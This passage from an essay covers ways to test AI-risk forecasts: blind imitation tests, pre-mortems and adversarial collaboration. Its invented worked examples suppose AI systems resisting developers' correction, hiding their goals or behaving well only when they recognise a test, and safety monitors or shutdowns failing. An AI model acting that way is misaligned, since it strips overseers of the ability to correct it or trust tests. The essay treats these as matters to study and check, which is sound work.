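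King's College London's *People are consistently and confidently wrong about those with opposing views* (2024) is less encouraging. It describes a study of 256 Americans who were highly confident that they understood their political opponents but were often wrong. People may find it easy to repeat the reasons for Brexit or for voting Republican, which they hear constantly, but much harder to work out what an opponent thinks about anything else. The arguments about AI risk are less familiar, even to many of the AI experts in Field's survey, so the high pass rates on Brexit and veganism may not carry over to AI risk.

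### AI risk, and language models as imitators

Liron Shapira, who hosts the show Doom Debates and is very worried about AI, prepared to debate Robin Hanson, an economist who is much less worried, by arguing Hanson's position. This is useful because a speaker who has to defend an opponent's view quickly finds out which parts he can't explain. But the exercise had no blind judges. The audience knew which side Shapira was on, and Fox's game stopped working under the same condition. The debate itself could serve as the other kind of check, the opponent's approval, because Hanson was there to correct any misreading. The 2023 forecasting study, in which the concerned and skeptical groups summarised each other's arguments, also relied on opponents' approval rather than blind judging.

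A blind test about AI risk would work better with unknown writers. Judges might recognise a prominent skeptic's prose or remember an argument from their blog. An organiser could instead recruit engineers and graduate students who doubt the sharp acceleration but haven't written about it.

An author who has no skeptics available might ask a language model to write as one. Models can imitate people in general. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* reports a randomised experiment with the three-party game, and describes the game as measuring "substitutability", meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without anyone noticing. But passing that test doesn't show that a model can pass for someone who doubts step 2.

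Research on political personas comes closer. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) treats a model's fidelity to a persona, its adherence to an ideology and the strength of its ideological content as separate measures. The distinction matters for scenario testing because a caricature could score high on adherence. A model that wrote "AI is all hype and will never do anything useful" would adhere firmly to a skeptical position, but few of the skeptics who expect experiments to slow research would accept the sentence. The paper also examines whether models produce stronger ideological content when someone engages with them, which would be a serious fault in a model that has to defend a skeptic's view over a long exchange.

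The earlier work the paper reviews gives reasons for caution. In a study covering 36 countries, models could express opposite cultural values but didn't consistently match the country or language of the persona they had adopted. Another study found that training a small model to be persuasive could make it less accurate. None of this work used the decisive test, in which people who hold a view try to tell a model's statement of it from a sincere one. Until someone runs that test on AI risk, real skeptics still need to check a model's statement of the skeptical view.

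Models may also be poor substitutes for human judges. The American party study tested ChatGPT on 48 of its statements in May 2024, and the model accepted even more fakes than human readers did, including an obviously sarcastic one. Current models may do better, but an organiser would have to check before relying on them. Imitators can now use models too, so anyone testing a person's understanding has to watch that person write or question them live. The study avoided this problem because it collected its statements before ChatGPT existed.

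### What a pass or a failure can hide

Judges may catch an imitator for reasons unrelated to the argument. In a second Econlib (2011) post, Caplan wrote that a question about current events would expose him because he doesn't follow the news, and that he would struggle to mimic political emotions he doesn't feel. The concerned reader might similarly give herself away by using terms common on LessWrong.

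An organiser can remove most of the clues in the style without changing the content by editing all the answers into one plain style, as Brand and colleagues did. They put every reason into the first person and removed insults. One person had written that opponents of vaccines were "idiots" who expected to become magnetic, and the raters saw "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me". Raters could still reject this answer because the caricature remained.

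Some clues that look like style are about content. When Caplan judged Libresco's first test, he wrote in another Econlib (2011) post that he treated long discussions of the problem of evil as a sign of a fake atheist. He thought the problem troubles Christians but atheists seldom make much of it. The concerned reader could make the same mistake by giving her imaginary skeptic the objection that worries *her* most. A judge who identified her as an impostor for that reason would have found a real gap in her understanding.

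The opposite worry is that someone can pass without understanding the view. For one reader of Libresco's account, the entry that seemed most certainly genuine contained the words "when I was in seminary", because he didn't expect an atheist to dare to pose as a priest. Fox suggested that a player imitating a true believer should "mix in some babble". Neither trick requires understanding theology or philosophy, though an organiser can ban invented life stories.

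Unfamiliar questions are a better defence. The organiser could ask how the writer's estimate for step 2 would change if the supply of chips doubled, or if small experiments turned out to predict the results of large ones very well. A writer who has only memorised skeptical phrases will struggle to answer, but one who knows how the parts of the argument depend on each other can work it out. If she answers new questions as skeptics do, she understands their view well enough to test a scenario, however she arrives at her answers.

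The people who hold a view also differ among themselves, which is why sincere writers in Libresco's tests sometimes scored badly. One liberal Christian complained that judges had taken her honest answers for an atheist's. In Alas, Blog's *Intellectual Turing Test Results*, a participant in a later test on social justice reported that he supports it but convinced 75% of readers that he opposed it. Among the entries by sincere supporters, his honest one tied as the entry readers thought most likely to be fake, though he thought he might have written it too hastily.

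A commenter on Libresco's account argued that sincere writers who want judges to believe them have a reason to present themselves as typical. Imitators then only have to copy the stereotype, which is easier than understanding real people. Libresco replied that she had told sincere writers to be honest, but the commenter answered that honest people still choose what to emphasise. He suggested collecting sincere statements from people who don't know the statements will be used in a test.

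For AI risk, it also helps to define the view narrowly. "Skeptics" include people who think current methods will soon stop improving and people who expect powerful systems that developers can control. They disagree with different steps of the scenario, and each might take the other for a fake. Atheists did this to one another in Libresco's second test, though she thought the exercise helped people notice divisions on their own side. Judges who doubt step 2 because experiments take time should see only entries that defend that position.

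Caplan thought the test could also give evidence about who is right. He argued that a position is more likely to be correct if learning to explain it almost always leads people to accept it, and less likely if people can explain it correctly and still reject it. This argument has some merit, but it needs evidence about many people, and those who learn a position well aren't a random sample. If skeptics of AI risk tend to stop reading early, as the commenter on Bensinger's post suggested, most people who can explain the case for AI risk would accept it even if it were false.

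Passing alone is even weaker evidence. One of Caplan's readers was sure he could pass as a socialist because he used to be one. Another mentioned Ken MacLeod, a socialist novelist whose libertarian characters argue so convincingly that a libertarian society has given prizes to two of his books. Libresco passed as a Christian while she was an atheist and later became a Catholic, but a former Catholic could have passed just as easily.

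If the concerned reader passes, she has no reason yet to change her 70% estimate for step 2. If she fails, that estimate may depend on her reply to an objection that skeptics don't make, and she should ask the judges how they could tell she wasn't a skeptic.

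## Pre-mortems: assuming the scenario has failed and explaining why

An author can learn every objection skeptics make and still miss a problem nobody has raised. A team can look for such problems with a pre-mortem, in which people assume the scenario has failed and explain why. A pre-mortem needs no opponents or judges, so the team can do it in a single meeting.

### Klein's procedure

The psychologist Gary Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, described the method for project teams:

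1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going until they have recorded every reason.
5. The project manager later goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

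Teams more often ask what might go wrong. Answering means predicting trouble for a plan that colleagues like, and "nothing much" is an acceptable reply. In a pre-mortem, the leader announces that the plan has failed, so nobody has to argue that it could, and a person who finds a good reason looks clever instead of disloyal. McDermott (2023), who first saw the method as a new graduate at Klein's company, remembers feeling "pressure to say something insightful" to show that she belonged in the room.

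One of Klein's examples is a project to give military planners new computer algorithms. A team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the pre-mortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers turned out to have a much faster shortcut already, which they had been reluctant to mention.

### What the 30% figure measured

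Klein supports the method with one 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. He writes that imagining an outcome has already happened raises people's "ability to correctly identify reasons" for it by 30%, a figure other writers often repeat.

According to Collins in *The premortem*, the study found only that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so if someone listed about thirteen reasons instead of ten, the extra three might be the worst.

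Generating more reasons does not necessarily lead to a better plan. Rollier and Turner (1992), in *Creativity in Strategic Planning*, asked 64 people with an average of 20 years' business experience to write two plans each, one after reading scenarios set in the future and the other after reading scenarios written as if the events had already happened. They wrote an average of 15.0 planning statements when looking back and 13.5 when looking forward, a gain of 11%. Two retired planning executives then scored the plans on 18 questions about quality and found no significant difference on any of them. When the judges scored each statement separately, the backward-looking plans had higher total scores, but the average statement was no better.

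These scenarios described successful companies, so the experiment tested the change in viewpoint without the assumption of failure.

### Later experiments on confidence and risks

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the pre-mortem itself. As Collins describes the experiment, 178 university students assessed a plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak under one of five conditions: a pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons only, a critique or a control. The pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students went on to suggest solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

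Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who evaluated a university's response to a security breach. Students who imagined that the response had failed completely lost more confidence than those who imagined complete success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, those who worked alone lost about as much confidence as those in groups. This is mildly encouraging for an author without a team, but an experiment this small could easily have missed a real difference.

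Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Neither experiment tested this, because nobody carried out the plans. A student who became less sure of a good plan would have counted as a success for the method.

An experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016) is more informative because it measured the quality of the ideas. According to Collins, they divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used a pre-mortem and the rest brainstormed. A panel scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that the panel considered both creative and plausible, and they proposed better changes to the plan. They were also better at finding the surprising problems that had arisen in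 the real project on which the exercise was based. But because people worked in teams, the comparison involved only about 20 separate results.

A 2009 experiment with auditors gives pre-mortems some further support. Dickinson (2018) summarises it in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*. When 111 auditors from a large accounting firm looked for signs of possible fraud, those who used a pre-mortem identified more risks, and better ones, than those who brainstormed. Dickinson also notes that there is little research on the technique, despite its popularity.

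### Two pre-mortems for one AI scenario

A pre-mortem can test either an AI scenario's forecast or the safety measures meant to prevent harm. In a forecast pre-mortem, people assume that the scenario's end date has passed and the events did not happen. In a safety pre-mortem, they assume that the events did happen because the safety measures failed.

The concerned reader can run a forecast pre-mortem on the five-step example. Her original probability for the whole sequence was 10.1%, so she already expects it not to happen and would learn little from assuming that it didn't. She can learn more by taking one step at a time and assuming that it failed after all the earlier steps came true. All the figures below are invented.

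She begins with step 1, which she put at 80%. It is 2050, and no company has automated most of its AI research. One reason she writes down is that investors lost patience and stopped paying for large training runs. She had simply assumed that the money would continue. She now thinks there is a 20% chance of such a collapse, and that if it happens, the chance of automation by 2050 is only 40%. Her new estimate for step 1 is

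0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%.

For step 4, she assumes that a system had unintended goals but let its developers correct it. Perhaps it cared only about finishing its current task, so it had no reason to resist a correction that would take effect afterwards. She gives a 30% chance that training produces systems like this, and thinks only 20% of them would resist. This lowers her estimate for step 4 from 60% to 48%, and her probability for the whole sequence to 7.3%.

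She also writes that developers might notice unintended goals in weaker systems and fix them. But she had already considered this when she put step 3 at 60%, so she keeps that figure to avoid counting the same reason twice.

Some answers add a new route to catastrophe instead of changing an estimate. When she assumes that progress did not accelerate at step 2, she realises that a system might still gain power slowly over 20 years. Developers would have more time to respond, so she puts the probabilities of the last three steps on this route at 40%, 40% and 25%. The slow route adds about 0.9 percentage points, bringing her total probability of catastrophe to about 8%.

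An author who has put dates on the steps could also work backwards from the last one. *Backward planning* reports four experiments in which people who planned a task from end to beginning predicted later finishing times than people who planned it forwards. They were planning their own tasks, however, and nobody knows whether the effect carries over to forecasts about an industry.

The safety pre-mortem is harder for the skeptic, who has to explain a catastrophe that he considers very unlikely. Suppose he put the probability of step 5 at 25% because two safeguards would both have to fail: a monitor that detects dangerous actions and a procedure for shutting the system down. He gave each a 50% chance of failing and multiplied the two.

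When he assumes that both failed, the first explanation he thinks of is that the company was racing a competitor. It had cut spending on the monitor, and its managers put off the shutdown. He thinks such a race is as likely as not. In a race, each safeguard would fail 80% of the time, and otherwise only 20% of the time. Each still fails half the time overall, but they now tend to fail together:

0.5 × (0.8 × 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.2) = 34%.

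His estimate for the whole sequence rises from 0.76% to 1.0%. He has also found a weakness in the safety plan, which the company could reduce by giving the power to order a shutdown to someone who loses nothing from a delay.

Several of these reasons can be checked long before 2050.

| Reason for the assumed failure | Step | Early check |
|---|---|---|
| Investors stop paying for large training runs | 1 | Compare AI companies' revenue with their spending each year |
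| Systems care only about their current task | 4 | Test whether existing systems try to prevent changes that would take effect later |
| The monitor misses dangerous actions | 5 | Plant harmless imitations of such actions and count how many it detects |
| Managers put off a shutdown | 5 | Hold unannounced drills, and see whether the company has ever delayed a product after a failed safety test |
| A far more capable system hides its goals during tests | 5 | No direct check until such a system exists |

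Finding reasons for failure does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (*Premortems in Game Development Teams*, 2023) studied ten teams that did pre-mortems early in a year-long game project. The teams found an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, yet few teams simplified their games. People who run a pre-mortem on a scenario should therefore write a new estimate, branch or check beside each important reason before the session ends.

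### Explaining an outcome makes it seem likelier

The main danger of a pre-mortem is that explaining a failure can persuade people that it will happen. In a 1977 experiment, Ross, Lepper and colleagues asked people to read the case histories of psychiatric patients and explain why a patient might later have committed suicide, or contributed to the Peace Corps. The participants knew that the event was hypothetical, but explaining it made them think it more likely. After reviewing many such experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Derek Koehler concluded that people who explain an outcome temporarily treat it as true, and then interpret the other evidence accordingly.

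Being told about an outcome can have a similar effect. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) found that people judged an event more likely after hearing that it had happened, even if the report was false. The leader of a pre-mortem makes this kind of false report. Fischhoff and Beyth call the tendency "creeping determinism" and suggest that people trying to make sense of an outcome notice the facts that fit a coherent explanation of it.

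This bias may explain part of the drop in confidence that researchers consider the pre-mortem's main benefit. Keysor and her colleagues gave all the students the same security plan, but those who explained why it failed ended up less confident than those who explained why it succeeded. The drop is therefore poor evidence that the plan was bad. The concerned reader should change an estimate only when she can name the reason and say how much it matters, not because her scenario now feels less likely.

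People who write long scenarios may spend months explaining how the events could happen, which probably makes the events seem likelier to them than they should. A forecast pre-mortem makes them explain why the events didn't happen, although an hour-long exercise may not undo that effect.

The usual remedy is to explain both outcomes. Farnam Street, a blog about decision-making, describes a version of the pre-mortem in which half the group imagines a disaster and the other half a great success. Each person works alone and writes about why their imagined outcome happened. To test step 4, half the group could explain why a system resisted correction while the rest explain why it accepted correction. They could then swap, so that everyone explains both outcomes before giving a probability.

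The leader should not demand a long list from each person, because people judge how likely an outcome is partly by how easily reasons for it come to mind. Someone who has written down eleven ways to fail and struggles to think of a twelfth may conclude that failure is unlikely.

### Uses on safety plans and AI scenarios

None of the experiments above used an AI scenario, so any claim that pre-mortems improve AI scenarios relies on analogy with the flu plans, torpedoes and audits that were studied.

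Project teams have used pre-mortems where safety matters. EFCOG, an association of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 pre-mortems from almost eight years of projects at the Savannah River nuclear site and concluded that they had greatly helped teams identify risks. But the reviewers already used the technique, and the review was not a controlled experiment.

In AI safety, some writers have explained imagined failures without following Klein's procedure. Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019), for example, describes two ways in which AI could gradually go wrong. In one, society becomes very good at pursuing goals it can measure and loses control over the ones it can't. An essay like this can supply possible causes of failure for a safety pre-mortem, but because it has a single author, it cannot bring out doubts that team members have kept to themselves.

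### Devil's advocates, sincere dissenters and real opponents

A team could instead appoint a devil's advocate, a member assigned to argue against the plan. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters in experiments published in 2001. Sincere dissenters stimulated more original thinking in listeners, while devil's advocates tended to make them think of further arguments for what they already believed. One plausible explanation is that listeners don't feel they have to take an objection seriously if the speaker is only playing a part.

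A pre-mortem also involves pretence, since everyone knows the project has not failed. But it doesn't leave one person to argue against the rest, and people can use it to voice doubts they really have. The man who knew about the laptops sincerely disagreed but had not yet said so. Nemeth's experiments did not include pre-mortems, so they don't show whether reasons imagined by people without such doubts would work any better than a devil's advocate.

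This matters most when everyone in the room supports the scenario. They may list many reasons for failure, but only ones that leave their shared beliefs intact. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) found a related bias in four studies with 2,345 people, who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure made people less confident, especially compared with imagining success, but it also made them more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. They were no more likely to act to improve their results.

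These people were explaining their own failures individually, and a group explaining a failed scenario might behave differently. Still, supporters of the five steps might well show the same bias. They could attribute a peaceful 2050 to a war that stopped chip production or a law that passed by a single vote. Either explanation would let them keep believing that the catastrophe would otherwise have happened. They would find it harder to write that training does not produce the unintended goals they expected.

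A leader can ask each person for at least one reason that begins "We were wrong to believe that". This should help, but supporters would still choose which belief to question and how seriously to take the answer. The concerned reader gave a 30% chance that systems would care only about their current task. A skeptic who has trained many such systems might say 70%. Her estimate for step 4 would then fall to 32% instead of 48%, and her probability for the whole sequence would be 4.8% instead of 7.3%. She can't find out from another pre-mortem which figure is closer to the truth, so she and the skeptic would have to agree on a test.

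## Adversarial collaboration: designing a test together with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, the concerned reader and the skeptic would look together for evidence on whether training produces systems that care only about their current task. The method has five parts:

- The participants hold opposing views about a question of fact.
- They design a test that both sides accept as fair.
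- Before anyone sees the results, each participant writes down a prediction and what each possible result would mean for their view.
- An arbiter whom both sides trust often keeps the records, collects the data and settles disputes about the design.
- They publish the results together, and anyone who still disagrees adds a separate discussion.

When scientists disagree, one usually publishes a critique, the other replies, and the critic writes a rejoinder. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls this "angry science" in *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge. He complains that critics typically attack a straw man and then claim to have destroyed the whole position.

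Kahneman gave adversarial collaboration its name, but he wasn't the first to try it. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman presented it as a new method in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). Edwin Locke then told them about his 1988 paper with Gary Latham and Miriam Erez. Latham and Erez had reached very different results about whether people should take part in setting their own goals, so they designed experiments together to find out why. In an *Erratum* (November 2001), Kahneman and his co-authors accepted that the method, "though good, is not new", and apologised.

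### The dispute about Linda

The 2001 paper concerned the conjunction effect, a famous error in reasoning. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had asked people to read about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. Most people thought Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Readers of AI scenarios make the same mistake if they find a story more probable after its author adds details. Kahneman and Tversky thought people were judging how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group.

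Other psychologists found that the error disappeared when they asked how many of 200 women like Linda fitted each description. But the same people had judged both descriptions, which may have alerted them to the rule. When Kahneman and Tversky gave the descriptions to separate groups in 1996, the error came back.

Ralph Hertwig objected that "and" is ambiguous. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites everyone who is either, so people asked about "bank tellers and active feminists" might have counted women in either group. In his experiment in Munich, the average estimates out of 1,000 women were 132 bank tellers, 337 "bank tellers and active feminists", and 125 "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

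Kahneman accepted that "and" can be ambiguous but doubted that people had misread it, and he thought the words "who are" pushed them towards the correct answer. He and Hertwig therefore chose a wording on which their predictions differed, "bank tellers and are feminists". Hertwig predicted that it would remove the error, and Kahneman that it wouldn't. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data.

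Separate groups of students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description. In the first experiment they also judged an unrelated category, high school teachers. Each side could then propose one more experiment. Hertwig asked for one with no unrelated category, and Kahneman asked for one with five, which the students had to rank before giving any numbers. The last column below comes from *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), which repeated the version with no unrelated category on 1,032 people.

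| Average estimate out of 100 | First experiment (one unrelated category) | Hertwig's (none) | Kahneman's (five) | 2021 replication (none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

Kahneman's prediction was right in the first and third experiments and Hertwig's was right in the second, which nobody involved had expected. Both men had also predicted that the phrase "bank tellers who are feminists" would remove the error, but in the first experiment it drew an average estimate of 34.6, well above the 24.6 for bank tellers. Results also varied for a second character, the rebellious and artistic James. Students who estimated how many people like him were "Republicans and artists" showed no error in the first experiment but did in the other two.

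Hertwig and Kahneman published separate interpretations. Hertwig pointed out that the five unrelated categories had lowered the estimate for bank tellers but barely changed the estimate for "bank tellers and are feminists". A researcher could therefore make the error appear or disappear by choosing which other categories to include. He still thought ambiguity explained the second experiment, though he agreed that it had mattered less in the other two.

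Kahneman considered the ambiguity explanation conclusively refuted. He suggested that an unrelated category encourages people to compare typical members of groups, while a question asked alone lets them concentrate on the wording. He admitted he had thought of this only after seeing the results, but he proposed a test. If he was right, the error should return in Hertwig's version when people are slightly distracted.

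The replication is a problem for both Hertwig and Kahneman. With no unrelated category, people made the error about Linda equally often with both wordings, which is evidence against Hertwig's view. It also suggests that Kahneman had explained a difference that may have been a fluke. For James, neither wording produced the error. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that James seemed less typical of an artist than Linda did of a feminist. They recruited American online workers instead of students, which might also explain some of the differences.

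### Deciding in advance what a result would mean

Mellers and colleagues ended with a protocol based on what had gone wrong. Participants should look for results that would change their minds at least a little, and say how they would interpret results they don't expect. The arbiter records this, because people later disagree about what they said. Everyone accepts beforehand that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may then propose another experiment. The arbiter controls the data, limits the length of each side's separate discussion, has the casting vote on where to publish, and can publish with one side if the other stops cooperating. Everyone works to deadlines, since delays tend to cause quarrels.

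Kahneman had learned why participants need a second experiment while working with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. They disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment, and she would agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When he got that result, she would find a convincing reason within minutes why it fitted her theory after all. He did the same when she tested his theory. Kahneman says it was as if the loser had gained 15 IQ points.

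He thinks this happens because, before a result is known, people can't easily find the small change to their theory that would let it account for an unwelcome result. Once they know the result, they can work backwards from it to find that change, so they break their commitments in good faith.

The concerned reader and the skeptic can reduce this problem by including possible excuses in their predictions. Suppose they give existing systems 100 tasks. In each one, the system learns that its developers will change its goals after the task ends, and it has an easy way to stop them. The readers agree that if systems care only about their current task, there is an 80% chance that they will interfere in fewer than five tasks. If systems care about more than that, the chance is 40%. These figures are invented. If the systems do interfere in fewer than five tasks, Bayes' rule raises the concerned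 reader's probability that systems care only about their current task from 30% to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 46%.

| Probability that systems care only about their current task | Before the test | Fewer than five tasks | Five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned reader | 30% | 46% | 13% |
| Skeptic | 70% | 82% | 44% |
| Concerned reader, expecting some systems to behave well because they recognise the test | 30% | 33% | 22% |

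Either result would move both readers in the same direction, but neither would bring them to agreement.

Suppose the systems interfere in two tasks. The concerned reader may want to reply that they behaved well because they recognised the test. If she believes this could happen, she should say so before the test and raise the 40% to perhaps 70%. As the last row shows, she would then learn little from either result, so she can't use this excuse to dismiss a low result and still treat a high one as strong evidence for her view. If both readers notice this early enough, they can look for a test that systems would find harder to recognise.

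### Regret, expert intuition and consciousness

Kahneman's collaborations seldom produced a winner. Before one of them, he had claimed that people regret what they did more than what they didn't do. Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec found that old people spend more time regretting what they hadn't done. Kahneman replied that this regret is wistful and almost pleasant. He later said that "everyone was wrong", because their joint experiment showed that it is mostly wistful but can also be intense.

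Kahneman's most satisfying collaboration was with Gary Klein, who devised the pre-mortem. Klein admired the intuitions of experts, and Kahneman had spent much of his career studying how intuition fails. Intuition clearly succeeds in some cases and fails in others, so they asked when people should trust it. After six or seven years of work, over objections from colleagues on both sides, they published a 2009 paper subtitled "A Failure to Disagree". They agreed, roughly, that people can trust an expert's intuition when the expert works in a predictable environment, has practised for a long time and gets prompt feedback. Nobody who forecasts an AI catastrophe gets feedback on that forecast, so by this standard neither of the two readers should rely on intuition alone.

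Even then the two men kept their basic attitudes. Klein still enjoyed stories in which bureaucratic rules lead to stupid mistakes, and Kahneman preferred stories in which smug experts are wrong. They could agree on the boundary without a new experiment because each already accepted that the other was sometimes right. People who disagree about whether something will ever happen may not be able to do this.

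The largest experimental collaboration so far tested two theories of consciousness. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and the theory's supporters think the relevant network lies mainly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front, plays a major part.

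In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 256 people while they looked at faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Supporters of integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronised for as long as the image was visible. Supporters of the workspace theory predicted one burst of activity at the front of the brain when the image appeared and another when it disappeared. Both groups agreed beforehand what would count as a pass or a failure. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data, using a third of the participants to refine the analysis and the rest for the final test.

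Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture, but the researchers didn't find the sustained synchronisation there that integrated information theory requires. They also generally found no second burst at the front, and the prefrontal cortex carried little information about some features of the pictures, such as which way a face was turned. Both theories therefore passed some tests and failed other important ones.

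Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they tested where each theory locates consciousness in the brain, not its mathematical or computational core. A theorist can therefore change the location and keep the core. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the researchers declined to give a verdict, and supporters of the workspace theory have since published their own interpretation of the data. Kahneman had predicted that theorists in such projects would break their promise to take unwelcome results seriously. A separate interpretation doesn't prove him right, since his own protocol allows for one, but outsiders should check whether that interpretation relies on arguments the theorists made beforehand.

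Another difficulty is that every theory needs a prediction for every experiment. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from another collaboration on consciousness, warns that researchers may then compromise on tests of peripheral claims. Supporters of some theories may also have to add assumptions to get a prediction, and so have little confidence in it. The two readers could end up testing a peripheral claim if they chose a coding benchmark because it is easy to score, since neither reader's view of step 4 depends on how well systems write code.

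### How participants judge the method

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) invited 87 people from 18 projects to describe their experiences for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, and 29 people from 13 projects did. Most found the collaboration harder than their usual projects, largely because they had to agree on methods first. Serious conflict was rare. Most rated the resulting work above their other research, and nobody rated it lower. All but two said they would do it again, though nine of those willing had reservations.

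They were less clear about whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. The question was whether *either* side had shifted, so some who said yes may have meant only their opponent. Nobody said the results favoured their opponent's view, and five people complained that their opponent hadn't changed enough. Isch and colleagues know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted complete defeat.

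Perhaps most scientific disputes are between people who are each partly right. An arbiter of several collaborations said the results tended to show that both sides had exaggerated. But people tend to read mixed results in their own favour, and those who expect to lose may refuse to take part. The survey can't show how often the method fails, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration answered it. It also relied on participants' memories, since nobody had measured their beliefs before and after the collaboration.

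A longer collaboration studied working memory, the small amount of information people keep in mind while they think. Supporters of three rival theories worked together for several years, with laboratories in different countries, and two laboratories ran each study simultaneously. *Dual-Task Costs in Working Memory* (Doherty, Belletier and colleagues, 2018) reports four of their experiments, on whether people remember less while doing a second task. The participants' own account of the collaboration, *How Do Scientific Views Change?* (Cowan, Belletier and colleagues, 2020), argues that senior researchers won't usually abandon their theories, but that the theories become more alike because each has to explain the same growing set of results.

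Kahneman was more pessimistic, saying that "people simply don't change their minds about anything that matters", and he used himself as an example. He had devoted a chapter of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* to studies of priming, in which small cues supposedly change people's behaviour. After other researchers discredited many of those studies, he publicly retracted the chapter, yet he couldn't think of one important opinion he had changed as a result.

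He still thought the method worthwhile, because other people can change their minds even if the participants don't. He also believed that researchers unknowingly choose experiments that are likely to support their views, while an opponent pushes for ones that might embarrass them. Many survey participants had noticed something similar, and became more skeptical of behavioural science after seeing how much depends on a study's design. For an AI scenario, this suggests judging a collaboration partly by whether its readers learn something, even if both authors keep their original forecasts.

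### Language models as assistants

Much of the extra work is finding out exactly what each side claims, and language models can help with that. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a collaboration that used them. People who look at a set of faces overestimate the share that belong to an ethnic minority. Two groups of researchers disagreed about whether the overestimate is larger when that group is also a minority where the viewers live.

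The models extracted each side's claims, organised them and suggested experiments. The researchers identified the main disagreements, improved the designs and ran two experiments, varying the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities. Participants overestimated the minority's share, especially when that group was also a minority in their own community. After seeing the results, the two sides differed less in their confidence in the main hypotheses.

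This is a better outcome than Kahneman would have predicted, but the models may not be the reason for it. Mellers and colleagues point out that they didn't compare their method with an ordinary adversarial collaboration. Clear results on a narrow question might have brought the two sides together anyway.

They also suggest that a model can make the process seem fairer by acting as an impartial observer. This might work less well in a dispute about AI itself. A skeptic could reasonably object to a model built by a company that has publicly warned about AI risk, and the concerned reader could object to one whose developer wants lighter regulation. The two readers could have models from different companies summarise their claims, and correct the summaries themselves before an arbiter uses them.

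*Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026) moves the whole process into a computer simulation, so that software can choose experiments that distinguish between rival theories. This could help people find a good test quickly. But a simulation depends on its designers' assumptions, and if the two readers disagree about what training does to a system's goals, they will probably disagree about how to simulate training.

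### Disputes that no experiment can reach

No experiment can test step 5, the catastrophe itself, so the two readers can't use one to settle their argument. Hertwig's second experiment surprised everyone involved, but people who only exchange arguments are less likely to discover a fact that neither side wanted. Other researchers could also repeat the experiment 20 years later, whereas no one can rerun the period up to 2050.

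McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, propose a procedure for disputes of this kind. One person defends a theory and the other criticises it. They first agree on the main points of dispute and on what kind of argument would count as an answer. The critic then writes a steelman of the theory and practises defending it, while the defender corrects any mistakes. People who steelman alone lack this check. Next, the critic develops objections to the agreed version, and the defender tries to answer them using arguments already published.

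They repeat the last two stages until one side concedes something. The critic may concede that the theory survives an objection, but only because of a new, non-obvious argument, or the defender may concede that the theory needs a revision or a new idea. If the defender can answer every objection with familiar arguments, the collaboration hasn't yet succeeded and the two sides have nothing to publish.

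McQueen and Müller tested each other's theories in two adversarial collaborations. In *Realism about the external world*, Müller defends the view that reality consists fundamentally of first-person states and that the physical world emerges from them. McQueen, who believes in an external world, explains the theory as well as he can and then attacks it. His objections led to new developments in the theory, and the two leave readers to decide whether these are good enough. In the other collaboration, McQueen defended a proposal about consciousness and quantum physics. They worked out a very simple case with a neutral mediator and found that the proposal needed surprisingly many extra terms.

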